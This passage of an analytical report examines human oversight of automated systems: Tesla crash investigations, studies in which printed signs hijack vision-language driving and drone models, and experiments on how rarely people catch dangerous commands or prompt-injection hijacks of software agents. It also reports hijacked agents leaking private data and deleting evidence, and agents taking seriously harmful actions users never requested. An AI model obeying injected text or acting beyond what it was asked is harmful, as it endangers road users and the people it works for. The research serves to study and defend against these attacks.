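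NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged, which is probably right for many of them. But late braking can't distinguish a driver who was looking at a phone from one who was watching and expected the car to stop, like the test-track drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view.

In another 111 crashes, the driver had apparently turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering without realising it, while the car went on controlling its speed. Of the 55 such cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds later in 43. These drivers may have known what was on the road but misunderstood what their own car was doing. A supervisor likewise has to understand what the agent is doing during a hijack.

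Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023. NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2024 and said it would open another into whether the recall had worked (The Washington Times, 2024).

The regulator has since turned to Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also requires constant supervision. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), into cars that, among other things, drove through red lights. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles.

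A separate inquiry concerns cases where sun glare, fog or dust impairs the car's cameras and the car doesn't warn the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla questions about nine crashes in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and wrote that the drivers may not have known that the system was struggling or that they were responsible for intervening. No recall appears to have followed by early December 2026.

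### What crash files cannot show

Crash data mostly leave out successful supervision, because a driver who notices in time that the car has missed a barrier, and brakes, usually has no crash to report. NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes would mean that drivers caught half of the hazards Autopilot missed if it missed 422, and 99% if it missed 21,100, but nobody knows how many it missed. The finding that 82% of drivers in the crash data braked late or not at all doesn't show how often drivers catch hazards either, because those who brake early tend not to be included.

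The files also miss many crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company mainly when an airbag or similar device has gone off, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. A damaged antenna or poor mobile coverage can also stop the data from arriving.

Crash reports that do reach the regulator can be hard to interpret. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey in August 2026 in which a Tesla crossed into oncoming traffic and killed another driver. Police said the driver had lost control. Tesla's report to NHTSA lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged", but the public version is redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further cases in November and raised the same concern about redaction.

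Carmakers must report a fatal crash if the driver-assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so even a confirmed status of "engaged" does not establish that the system caused the crash. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

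To estimate how often supervisors succeed, a regulator would need records of the hazards they caught as well as the ones they missed. California's test programmes recorded some successful takeovers, but by professionals whose job was to watch the car. A comparable record for owners would have to separate takeovers to avoid a collision from takeovers just to change lanes.

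## Injected instructions in vehicles and what a driver would see

Most of the failures so far began when a car failed to detect something, such as a barrier or a lane marking. Some newer driving software can also fail by reading a sign correctly and obeying it when it shouldn't. An attacker may then be able to redirect a passing car with just a printed sign.

### How words on a sign can steer a car

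The software at risk uses a vision-language model, which is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the usual design as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

Here $f_v$ converts the camera images $I$ into vectors (lists of numbers), and $f_t$ does the same for the developers' written prompt $p$. The language model $f_l$ combines the two and produces the output $y$. Both sets of vectors have the same format, so words on a roadside sign can act as instructions, just as a stranger's email can.

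A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model with an added component that turns its output into a path for the car. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes one example, Nvidia's Alpamayo, which takes in camera images, a text prompt and the car's recent path. The prompt is an instruction to write out its reasoning and then give the path it will follow. Words in the scene that change the reasoning can therefore change where the car goes.

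Earlier driving software lacks this vulnerability. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares several research systems, and two of the older ones, UniAD and VAD, take camera images but no text prompt. They learned to plan a path from pictures of the road and have no language model to interpret sentences. Such software can recognise a stop sign or a speed limit, but only by matching it to a fixed list of categories, which doesn't include a board that says "turn left here".

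Researchers have fooled older software in other ways, misleading lane detection with dirty-looking patches on the road and making laser scanners register objects that weren't there. Those attacks corrupt the car's measurements, whereas a planted sign works because the car reads it accurately.

Carmakers have good reasons to want a car that can read. Burbano's team points out that self-driving cars struggle with road workers directing traffic with hand-held signs. Liao and colleagues found that language-based systems handled most kinds of sensor trouble, such as fog and motion blur, better than older systems did, but remained vulnerable to prompt tampering.

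### What the signs did in tests

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) calls CHAI the first academic study of this kind of injection against machines that act in the physical world. The attacker in the study cannot touch the vehicle or its software and can only put a sign where the cameras will see it. The researchers did assume that the attacker knows the system's task and its standing prompt. They used a search program to find signs that worked on many different images, and tested them on two models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, in four settings:

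- DriveLM, a research driving system, asks the model questions about six camera views and then asks what the car should do. The researchers used real street photographs in which the wrong action could cause a collision.
- A drone making an emergency landing has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one.
- CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, has to find a particular police car.
- A small robotic vehicle has to stop because another vehicle is blocking its way.

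The highest success rates were 81.8% on DriveLM, 72.8% on the simulated drone landing and at least 87% on the small vehicle. For aerial tracking, the paper's introduction gives 95.5%, but its detailed results show 92% to 92.5%.

The next table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows give results for images that the search program had not used.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
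|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5 often chose the dangerous action with no sign present, so on DriveLM the sign added only about 18 percentage points to the rate. With GPT-4o, the sign caused nearly all the wrong answers. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading, which suggests that a more capable model can be easier to hijack.

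A supervisor could detect some hijacks, but not all, from the models' stated reasons. On the small vehicle, GPT-4o noted the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then took the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward", so the hijack is visible in its explanation. In a street photograph with pedestrians on a crossing, the planted sign changed the answer from braking to turning left, but the model cited the traffic signal and the road markings. If a car displayed that explanation on its screen, both the turn and the reason for it would seem ordinary to the driver.

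Not every sign worked. In one example, the model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but went ahead when the same word appeared in slightly different colours. To a person, the two signs mean the same thing, so a driver who noticed them couldn't tell which was dangerous.

All these figures are based on answers to individual images. A moving car makes many decisions as it approaches a sign, and a later one might correct an early mistake or repeat it. The researchers also tested the drone landing in complete simulated flights. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. When a roof strewn with debris had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone went to that roof in 92% of flights.

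The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* warns that a sign can make the AI push through redundant safety measures. The driving tests didn't show this, because they measured the model's commands, not whether a separate emergency-braking system would have overridden them.

GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 are also general-purpose models from 2024, and Burbano's team left models trained specifically for driving to later work. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested one such model, Alpamayo 1.5, and found that changing the wording of its navigation commands altered both its stated reasoning and its planned path. This shows that misleading words can still affect the driving of a model trained to drive, but it isn't evidence about signs, because an attacker would need access to the car's text input.

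*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops one of CHAI's more demanding assumptions. Its attacker places text in a physical scene without knowing what the user has asked or having any access to the system. The study isn't specific to cars, but it weakens the argument that keeping a car's prompt secret would protect the car.

### Why a car can't just ignore signs

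In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) explain why making a model disregard any words it sees fails as a remedy for injected instructions. They use the example of three signs that all say "turn right". One directs traffic around a roadblock, one belongs to a car park, and one leads off a cliff. A car has to obey the first and disregard the other two, but the words alone don't distinguish them. The researchers call a model's difficulty with such choices trust boundary confusion.

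Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on editing images and planning how a robot should handle objects. Each model received a user's typed instruction and an image containing text that conflicted with that instruction. Some of the text was helpful, such as a warning that a microwave was out of use, and some was misleading.

Most of the models could read the text more than 80% of the time, but they varied a lot in how often they followed it. In one comparison, GPT-4o followed 65% of the helpful text and 8% of the misleading text. GPT-5 followed 3.7% of the helpful text and none of the misleading text. Claude followed slightly more of the misleading text (11.5%) than of the helpful text (9.3%). A car that ignored planted signs as GPT-5 did would probably also drive past a genuine warning such as "Road Closed".

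These rates for misleading text are far below CHAI's, even for GPT-4o, which both teams tested. One reason is that Chang's team used plain text in this comparison, while Burbano's team searched for signs that worked. Another is that the models in Chang's tests had a user's instruction to weigh against the sign, whereas DriveLM in the CHAI tests was only asked what the car should do. A car following a route also has such an instruction, so CHAI's figures may overstate the danger to it, at least when the sign contradicts the route. They seem more relevant to a sign that says "proceed", because the route may also require going ahead.

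Chang and colleagues propose a defence that calls the model three times. In the first call, the model lists every piece of text and every symbol in the scene. In the second, it compares the list with the user's instruction and judges whether the list contains a legitimate warning or an attempt to redirect the task. In the third, it plans the action, with orders to either follow or disregard the text.

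With the three-step defence, misleading text succeeded in 2.46% of cases on average across the seven models, and most models followed more than 95% of the helpful text. A simpler filter that removed all embedded instructions blocked every misleading one but also every helpful one. The three-step defence did much worse against tiny pixel changes calculated with full access to the model. These attacks succeeded 34% to 56% of the time, though Chang's team considers them less practical in the physical world than in digital images.

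For driving, the only evidence is a case study on edited street photographs. The unprotected model was told to drive ahead, but it turned right when a billboard read "turn right". It also drove past a "Road Closed" sign. With the defence, it ignored the billboard and stopped at the sign. These two correct answers are encouraging but don't give a success rate. The defence also needs three model calls instead of one, and the researchers acknowledge that the delay could be a problem for a car.

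### Cars on sale

At least two Chinese carmakers, XPeng and Li Auto, now sell cars that use vision-language-action models to drive. XPeng began the full rollout of its second-generation system on 22 September 2026, along with a Lite version for cars with less computing power, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup with XOS 6.3.0* (2026). XPeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, ranks the Lite version among the best Level 2 systems in China, so the driver must still supervise it. Li Auto says its system, Mach VLA, has a response time of 0.28 seconds. In June it promised a new version for the third quarter, according to 凤凰网科技's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026).

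These systems differ from those in the experiments in ways that could matter to an attacker. Sia (2026), in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*, explains that a conventional vision-language model needs several seconds for each decision on the Orin-X, an Nvidia chip for cars. To speed this up, XPeng condenses the images from seven cameras before they reach the main model, keeping details such as traffic lights, pedestrians and lane markings and using less processing on the sky and empty road. XPeng says the whole redesign makes the model up to 40 times faster on that chip.

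This might discard a planted poster before the model can read it. But a sign that resembles a traffic sign could get through for the same reason real ones do.

CHAI works best when a model writes its decision in words and the car then carries it out. *XPENG unveils X-Mind framework to advance predictive AI for autonomous driving* (Monika, 2026) describes a framework in which the car reasons in images before it decides. Such a model may be harder to redirect with a sentence, although it could still have learned what written commands mean.

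Neither Burbano's team nor Chang's tested a car on the market, so an XPeng or Li Auto owner can't use their success rates to judge how likely an attack is to work. Independent testers would have to drive those cars past planted signs to find out.

### From the driver's seat

Both teams tested models without a human supervisor, and Chang's team leaves studies with people to future work. What a driver would do therefore has to be inferred, mainly from the experiments on silent failures. In a few studies of other attacks on cars, researchers have asked people what they would notice.

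*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) showed 100 people still images from a driver's viewpoint, taken between 3 seconds and 1 second before a patch on the road would mislead the car's lane-centring system. It asked them whether they would take over, without mentioning security. Two of the three patch designs seemed as innocent to them as a normal road repair.

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reports a study in which 30 people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car. When shown a picture of a conspicuous patch from an earlier attack, 80% said they would take over. People evidently react to things that look strange, but saying in a parked car that they would take over is much easier than doing it at speed.

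A planted sign can be legible without looking strange. Drivers pass hundreds of signs and have no reason to treat any of them as a command to their car. They may not be able to read the planted one, since CHAI also worked in Chinese and Spanish. They may also never see it, because a car's cameras face sideways and backwards as well as forwards. A driver who does read it could also be deceived, because if a board saying "turn left" looks like a diversion, the driver will think the car is right to turn and will no longer be an independent check on it.

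The timing is tight even for a driver who isn't deceived. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a crossing with people on it, and a sign makes it continue when it should brake. With the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds from Zhang and colleagues' review, the car covers

$$13.9 \times 2.72 \approx 38 \text{ m}$$

before the driver touches the controls. That time starts only when the driver begins to doubt the car.

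A car that intends to stop gently, slowing by 3 metres per second every second, has to start braking about 32 metres before the crossing. Until then, the hijacked car is doing exactly what a normal car would do. An emergency stop at 7 metres per second every second takes about 14 metres. The driver therefore has the remaining 18 metres in which to doubt the car and hit the brake:

$$\frac{32 - 14}{13.9} \approx 1.3 \text{ seconds}$$

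A driver who became suspicious at the first possible moment and then took the average 2.72 seconds to respond would reach the brake pedal about 6 metres past the crossing. That average comes largely from people who weren't watching the road, so an attentive Level 2 driver should be faster. California's professional test drivers, who averaged 1.14 seconds, would just respond in time if they doubted the car within 0.2 seconds. An ordinary owner is more likely to give the car another second to brake because of expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the people but assumes the car will stop for them.

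Unlike a failure to brake, which soon looks wrong, a hijacked turn may look normal throughout. The car signals, slows to perhaps 20 km/h and follows a smooth curve into a side street. If the curve has a radius of 10 metres, the turn is about 16 metres long and takes 2.8 seconds. An average driver who starts to react the instant the wheel moves will therefore take control just as the turn ends. By then, the car may already have reached anyone crossing the side street.

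The slowing and the indicator give some earlier warning, but only to a driver who remembers that the car should go straight on.

Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker will remove the sign afterwards. Unless the car saved its camera images, crash investigators would then find a car with no obvious fault and a driver who was responsible for supervising it.

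## How often people catch harmful actions by software agents

The user of a software agent often has time to respond, unlike the driver of a hijacked car, but still has to read what the agent proposes and see that it is wrong. Researchers have begun to measure how often people catch harmful actions when they approve them one by one and when they watch the agent work.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

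Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, when it announced the switch to automated review in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment where the agent asked for permission before running commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

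The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

A tester who recognises an attack can stop it with one click on the approval prompt, so 13.6% is roughly the chance that a tester read the command and recognised the danger. The experiment can't show whether the other testers skipped the command or read it and saw nothing wrong.

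Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The later commands were presumably no harder to understand, so the testers were probably reading less, which is known as approval fatigue. The relative drop of about 70% is much steeper than the 30% drop in hazards detected by drivers in Greenlee's 40-minute simulator study.

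Part of the drop may also come from differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who approves everything immediately will get through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads each one, so hasty testers may be overrepresented in the late group. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command, so it's hard to say how much this matters.

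Fatigue built up during the session accounts for only a small part of the failures. If every tester had stayed as alert as those who saw the command early, the refusal rate would have risen from 13.6% to about 17%, and five in six dangerous commands would still have gone through. Some testers may have already had the habit of clicking "approve", which people can pick up from cookie banners and software installers. Others may not have understood the command. Wang and colleagues note that when prompts show the raw text of a command, as Claude Code's do by default, technical users can judge it but others typically can't.

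### How far to trust the 13.6%

The experiment probably understates how well people would catch harmful commands in their own work. The code didn't belong to the testers, so they had nothing to lose if the agent wiped it. They also knew the project less well than its owner would, which made odd commands harder to spot. And they could reasonably assume that nothing in an environment built for a study could do real damage, in which case approving a dangerous command wouldn't be a mistake.

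Other features of the experiment probably made people look better at catching harmful actions than they usually are. The testers knew that someone was judging their work, which tends to make people more careful. More importantly, the experimenters swapped in an obviously dangerous command, while an attacker would try to choose one that resembles the work in progress. People approved the obviously dangerous command 86% of the time, and they would presumably approve a disguised one at least as often.

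Giving each tester only one dangerous command makes the test more realistic, since most users have never seen an attack. But it also hides how the failures are distributed. Suppose an attacker makes five attempts against the same user. If every user has an independent 13.6% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.864^5 \approx 0.52$$

If instead 13.6% of users read every prompt and the rest read none, the chance that a user refuses at least one of the five attempts remains 13.6%. The difference matters to an employer because a single refusal can alert the whole company to an attack. But the chance of stopping all five attempts is higher in this case, at 13.6%, compared with about 1 in 21,000 if each attempt has an independent 13.6% chance of being stopped. The true chances are probably somewhere in between.

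Anthropic also had a product to justify. That doesn't change the count of 143, but the company decided which commands to use, whom to hire and whether to publish the result, and each choice could have favoured a low figure for humans. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully, though few of the 1,053 testers seem to have done so.

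Developers protecting their own code would probably catch a command this obvious more often than the testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time. But even if real stakes tripled that rate, developers would still approve about six in ten such commands. There's no good reason to expect them to do much better than the testers against a disguised command.

Harmful actions also get through in real projects, where people have their own work to protect. Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Deleting rows from a production database would count as seriously harmful. The figure leaves out any harmful actions that users refused, so it doesn't measure how often users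 miss them. Some of those users may also never have seen a prompt, because they had told the agent to stop asking.

### What approval rates can and can't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; an earlier Anthropic article reported 93%. Most prompts are harmless, so such a high rate is almost no evidence of whether users are paying attention.

Let $p$ be the share of prompts that are harmful, $H$ the share of harmful prompts that a user refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones that the user refuses. The approval rate is then

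$$A = 1 - \big[\,pH + (1-p)F\,\big]$$

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a user refuses 3% of the harmless ones. The approval rate is 96.9% if the user catches every harmful prompt and 97.0% if the user catches none. Anthropic's logs would therefore look almost the same in either case. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to insert a prompt known to be harmful and see whether the user refuses it, as the experiment with the testers did.

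The usage data do help with a question the experiment left open, which is how often people refuse harmless prompts. If the testers refused 3% of these, as ordinary users do of prompts in general, their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, measured by the same $d'$ that researchers use for drivers, was

$$d' = z(0.136) - z(0.03) \approx -1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78$$

A $d'$ of zero means that a person refuses dangerous and harmless commands equally often. After 50 prompts, the testers refused only 5% of dangerous commands. The same calculation gives a $d'$ of 0.24, so their refusals had little to do with whether a command was dangerous. These values are rough, because the 3% comes from different people, who refuse some commands simply because they want the agent to do something else.

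Users seem to read the agent's plans, since they reject 39% of them, but reading a plan won't necessarily expose a hijack. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single step. For example, "Reply to urgent emails" is a sensible plan whoever the recipients turn out to be. With indirect prompt injection, the user normally approves the plan before the agent opens the email that contains the attacker's instructions, so the plan is still harmless at that point.

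An approved plan can still limit what the agent does later. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took problematic actions less often when supervision centred on a plan, but having a plan did not improve people's ability to step in and correct such actions as much once they were visible. Much depended on whether people realised that they needed to make a decision.

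### Users who stop being asked

A refusal rate applies only to people who still see permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the other three quarters of sessions and none in that quarter, the overall rate would be about 10%.

Even that may be too high, because users can also switch off prompts for particular kinds of action. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either bypassed the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text commands that control a computer. By June 2026, about half of those who used the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any code written in a common programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action.

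*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. In one of these cases, the agent requested permission to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained, so a user could read the whole prompt and still have no basis for refusing.

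Approval fatigue can therefore lead users to switch off permission prompts or to keep approving requests without checking them. Switching off the prompts removes any chance to refuse a request, but these users at least know that they aren't checking. Users who keep clicking might still refuse something outrageous, as about one tester in seven did, but they may not realize how little they check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 70.1% said that they paid close attention to permission requests. They weren't the people in Anthropic's experiment, and some may well be as careful as they believe. But interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that such self-assessments are unreliable, because users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

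Besides approving prompts, the 17 experienced developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it in progress and reviewed the results. A developer who intends to inspect the finished code may reasonably approve each edit without much thought. Reviewing the code later works for mistakes that stay in it, because the developer can undo them. But it can't take back a password the agent has already sent to a stranger, and the code may contain no sign that this happened.

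*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. With experience, people seem to shift from approving individual actions to watching the agent work. This may be a better use of their limited attention, but whether they catch more harmful actions depends on how well people can spot trouble while an agent is working.

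### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with 22 people and recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. The researchers built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites, each containing one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. One site, for example, had a pre-ticked box for consent to sharing personal data.

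Each participant did eight tasks alone and watched Operator do the other eight. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation. While watching, participants saw the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another, and they could pause the recording. The researchers counted letting it play as approval and skipping the rest of the task as an objection.

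Tang and colleagues write that oversight improved avoidance of the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their detailed results avoidance rose in only ten, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two. The average avoidance rate across all 16 was 72% when people worked alone and 85% when they supervised. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice shifts a task's rate by about nine percentage points.

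Much of the credit for the 85% belongs to Operator. The researchers had also tested it without a supervisor, and it avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself. In the other five tasks, it stopped to ask the user what to do, so the outcome depended mainly on the person. Those five tasks look very different from the rest:

| Manipulation | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected by default | 33.3% avoided it | 80.0% |
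| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of these five | 32.8% | 54.0% |
| Average of the other eleven | 89.9% | 98.4% |

Supervising helped in four of the five tasks, but when the result depended on the person, people avoided the manipulation only about half the time. They did worst when the harmful step looked like normal practice. Many websites require registration, so a supervisor had little reason to object when the agent registered.

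People often succeeded without understanding what was wrong. They let the agent carry on until it did something unexpected, such as skipping past the terms and conditions, and then ended the task. This is a sensible rule for a supervisor facing an unfamiliar attack, because it doesn't require knowing how the attack works. But agents also do unexpected things for good reasons, so the rule can stop legitimate work. The results don't show how much, because every task in the study contained a manipulation and participants lost nothing by abandoning a task.

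### Attentional tunnelling

The supervisors avoided more manipulations but seem to have noticed fewer. When asked whether they had noticed a manipulation, people answered "no" 59% of the time after working alone and 66% of the time after supervising. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which a supervisor concentrates on the agent's actions and overlooks everything around them.

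People shopping alone see the alternatives because they have to look through the products to decide which one to click. When an agent makes that decision, the person watching tends to follow the cursor to whatever it has chosen. One participant said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Two others looked only at the browser tab the agent had opened and missed everything in the other tabs.

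The screen layout probably made this worse. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the plan and the live page, often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice, because the screen showed what it was doing but not the reason. They were working out the agent's intentions when they could have been checking the website.

The evidence for tunnelling comes mainly from these interviews. With 176 answers in each condition, the difference between 59% and 66% could easily be due to chance. But the participants' accounts are specific and agree with each other, and the effect resembles the behaviour of the test-track drivers who watched an obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it.

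Tunnelling, or focusing narrowly on the agent's actions, could help or hurt a supervisor's chances of catching a hijack. A supervisor who is following the agent's every move is looking in the right place when it starts to write a resignation letter. But the evidence that a less blatant action is wrong may be elsewhere, such as in the planted text further down the page or in the part of the user's task that the agent has stopped doing.

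The study is only a proxy for hijacking, because its websites tried to manipulate people while Operator kept pursuing the user's goal. A planted instruction targets the agent and may make it do something the user never requested, which could be easier to notice. When an extra item appeared in the shopping baskets of people working alone, 70% noticed and corrected it. An attacker who avoids such an obvious mismatch would face a supervisor who mostly accepts what the agent does.

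### People who used compromised agents

*The Obvious Invisible Threat* is closer to the case of injection. It tested six kinds of malicious web content on six agents and 39 people. The agents were highly vulnerable, and the people fell for many of the same pages. The researchers concluded that simple human oversight may not reliably prevent failures. Their result suggests that people and agents share some weaknesses. If so, a human check adds less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

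In the most direct test so far, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people used agents that an attack had already compromised. Each person spent about 20 to 25 minutes on three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate from a set of CVs or dealing with an inbox. Five tasks used indirect prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction in one CV that changed the agent's ranking of candidates. The other four interfered with the agent's memory or tools. In the inbox task, a malicious email led the agent to send private information in a reply and then delete the evidence.

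Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The answers depended on the kind of warning people had received:

| Warning | Reported something unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when output was suspicious | 25.0% |

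Only 2.7% of people correctly identified the attack. An alert had stopped some people at the suspicious output and made them acknowledge it, yet only 25% of them reported anything unusual, which is in some ways more discouraging. Some who missed the attack said the alerts had made them feel safer, because they took a warning as a sign that the system was well protected.

The rates are less precise than they look. Li and colleagues describe three randomly assigned groups of about 100 people each, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Unless the larger group was also random, the people who saw different warnings may have differed in other ways, so the comparison between warnings is weaker than it appears. The paper also reports that 85 people, or 28% of the total, perceived an attack, which is twice the overall rate of 14.1% implied by the table. This would make sense if the table's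 percentages refer to tasks and the 85 people each noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

It is also unclear whether everyone who reported something unusual had seen the attack. All the agents in the experiment were compromised, so it did not measure how often people would have called a normal agent's output questionable. Counting "unsure" answers as noticing inflates the rate further. But the participants were doing invented tasks for €9 an hour, and a manager hiring a real colleague would probably read the CVs more closely.

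Technical expertise gave no visible protection. Under the weakest warning, technical professionals noticed something 6.8% of the time and other users 9.6%. In a task where the agent recommended adding a malicious piece of software to a program, none of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this an expert's paradox and suggest that experts judge the quality of the output while trusting the process behind it. That explanation is plausible, but the differences between the groups are small enough to be chance.

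Participants who felt sure before the tasks that they could spot problems with AI noticed attacks about as often as those who didn't. About three quarters felt sure, and the same proportion reported often checking AI's work. Several participants' comments show how checking can fail. One participant checked the first few results against the source and, since they matched, trusted the rest. That would catch an agent that is generally careless, but an attacker needs only one wrong result among many correct ones.

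A backstop has to catch a harmful action in time to prevent it, so noticing it after the task is not enough. In the inbox task, the private information had already leaked when the researchers asked their question, so even the people who noticed had prevented nothing. Inattention doesn't explain all the misses, though, because some attacks left little to notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) illustrates how a hijacked agent can complete the user's task and leave no trace of the attack in its final answer. Someone who checks only that answer will miss the attack, however carefully they read. They would have to look in the sent folder or the agent's log of actions to find it.

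## How far the driving evidence applies to software agents

Researchers have studied drivers far more than people who supervise software agents. If the driving results apply to software agents, they could fill gaps in the software evidence, such as how people behave after weeks with a system that rarely fails. But the two jobs differ, in ways that sometimes make monitoring easier for the driver and sometimes for the person supervising software.

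| Feature | Driver | Agent user | Who has it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stopping on a motorway is dangerous | Usually harmless | Agent user |
| Undoing a mistake | Impossible after a crash | Often possible | Agent user |
| Holding an action for an answer | Impossible at speed | Possible with an approval prompt | Agent user |
| Records | Mostly useful to crash investigators | Available to the user | Agent user |
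| View of events | Direct, through the windscreen | Mostly what the software displays | Driver |
| Physical cues | Feels a swerve | None | Driver |
| Speed and number | One car, a few manoeuvres a minute | Faster than reading, sometimes several agents | Driver |
| Practice | Has a licence and years of driving | May never have done the task | Driver |
| Taking control | Wheel and pedals | Depends on the software | Driver |

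### Pausing and undoing

A user can act on much weaker evidence than a driver can. A mildly suspicious user can stop an agent, look around and let it continue, but a driver who brakes hard on a motorway because something feels odd may cause a crash. Restarting an agent is harder than pausing it, though. One developer told Dhanorkar and Passi that an agent "doesn't get back on track" after a correction midway, so the developer has to stop it, rewrite the prompt and begin again.

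A supervisor has more time to catch a hijack if the user can undo the agent's actions, because the deadline becomes the last moment at which undoing them still works. For example, a user has a month to restore a deleted email if the deleted-items folder keeps it for 30 days, but can't take back a password once the agent has sent it to a stranger.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), irreversible actions are rare. The company had a model classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But long tasks involve many calls. If each call independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a task of 100 calls includes at least one is

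$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$$

An attacker doesn't choose actions at random either. The resignation letter in OpenAI's example was an email, which nobody can take back once it is sent. A supervisor who tends to notice late can be a backstop only for actions that are still reversible by then, so the reversibility of the particular action matters, not how many actions are reversible on average.

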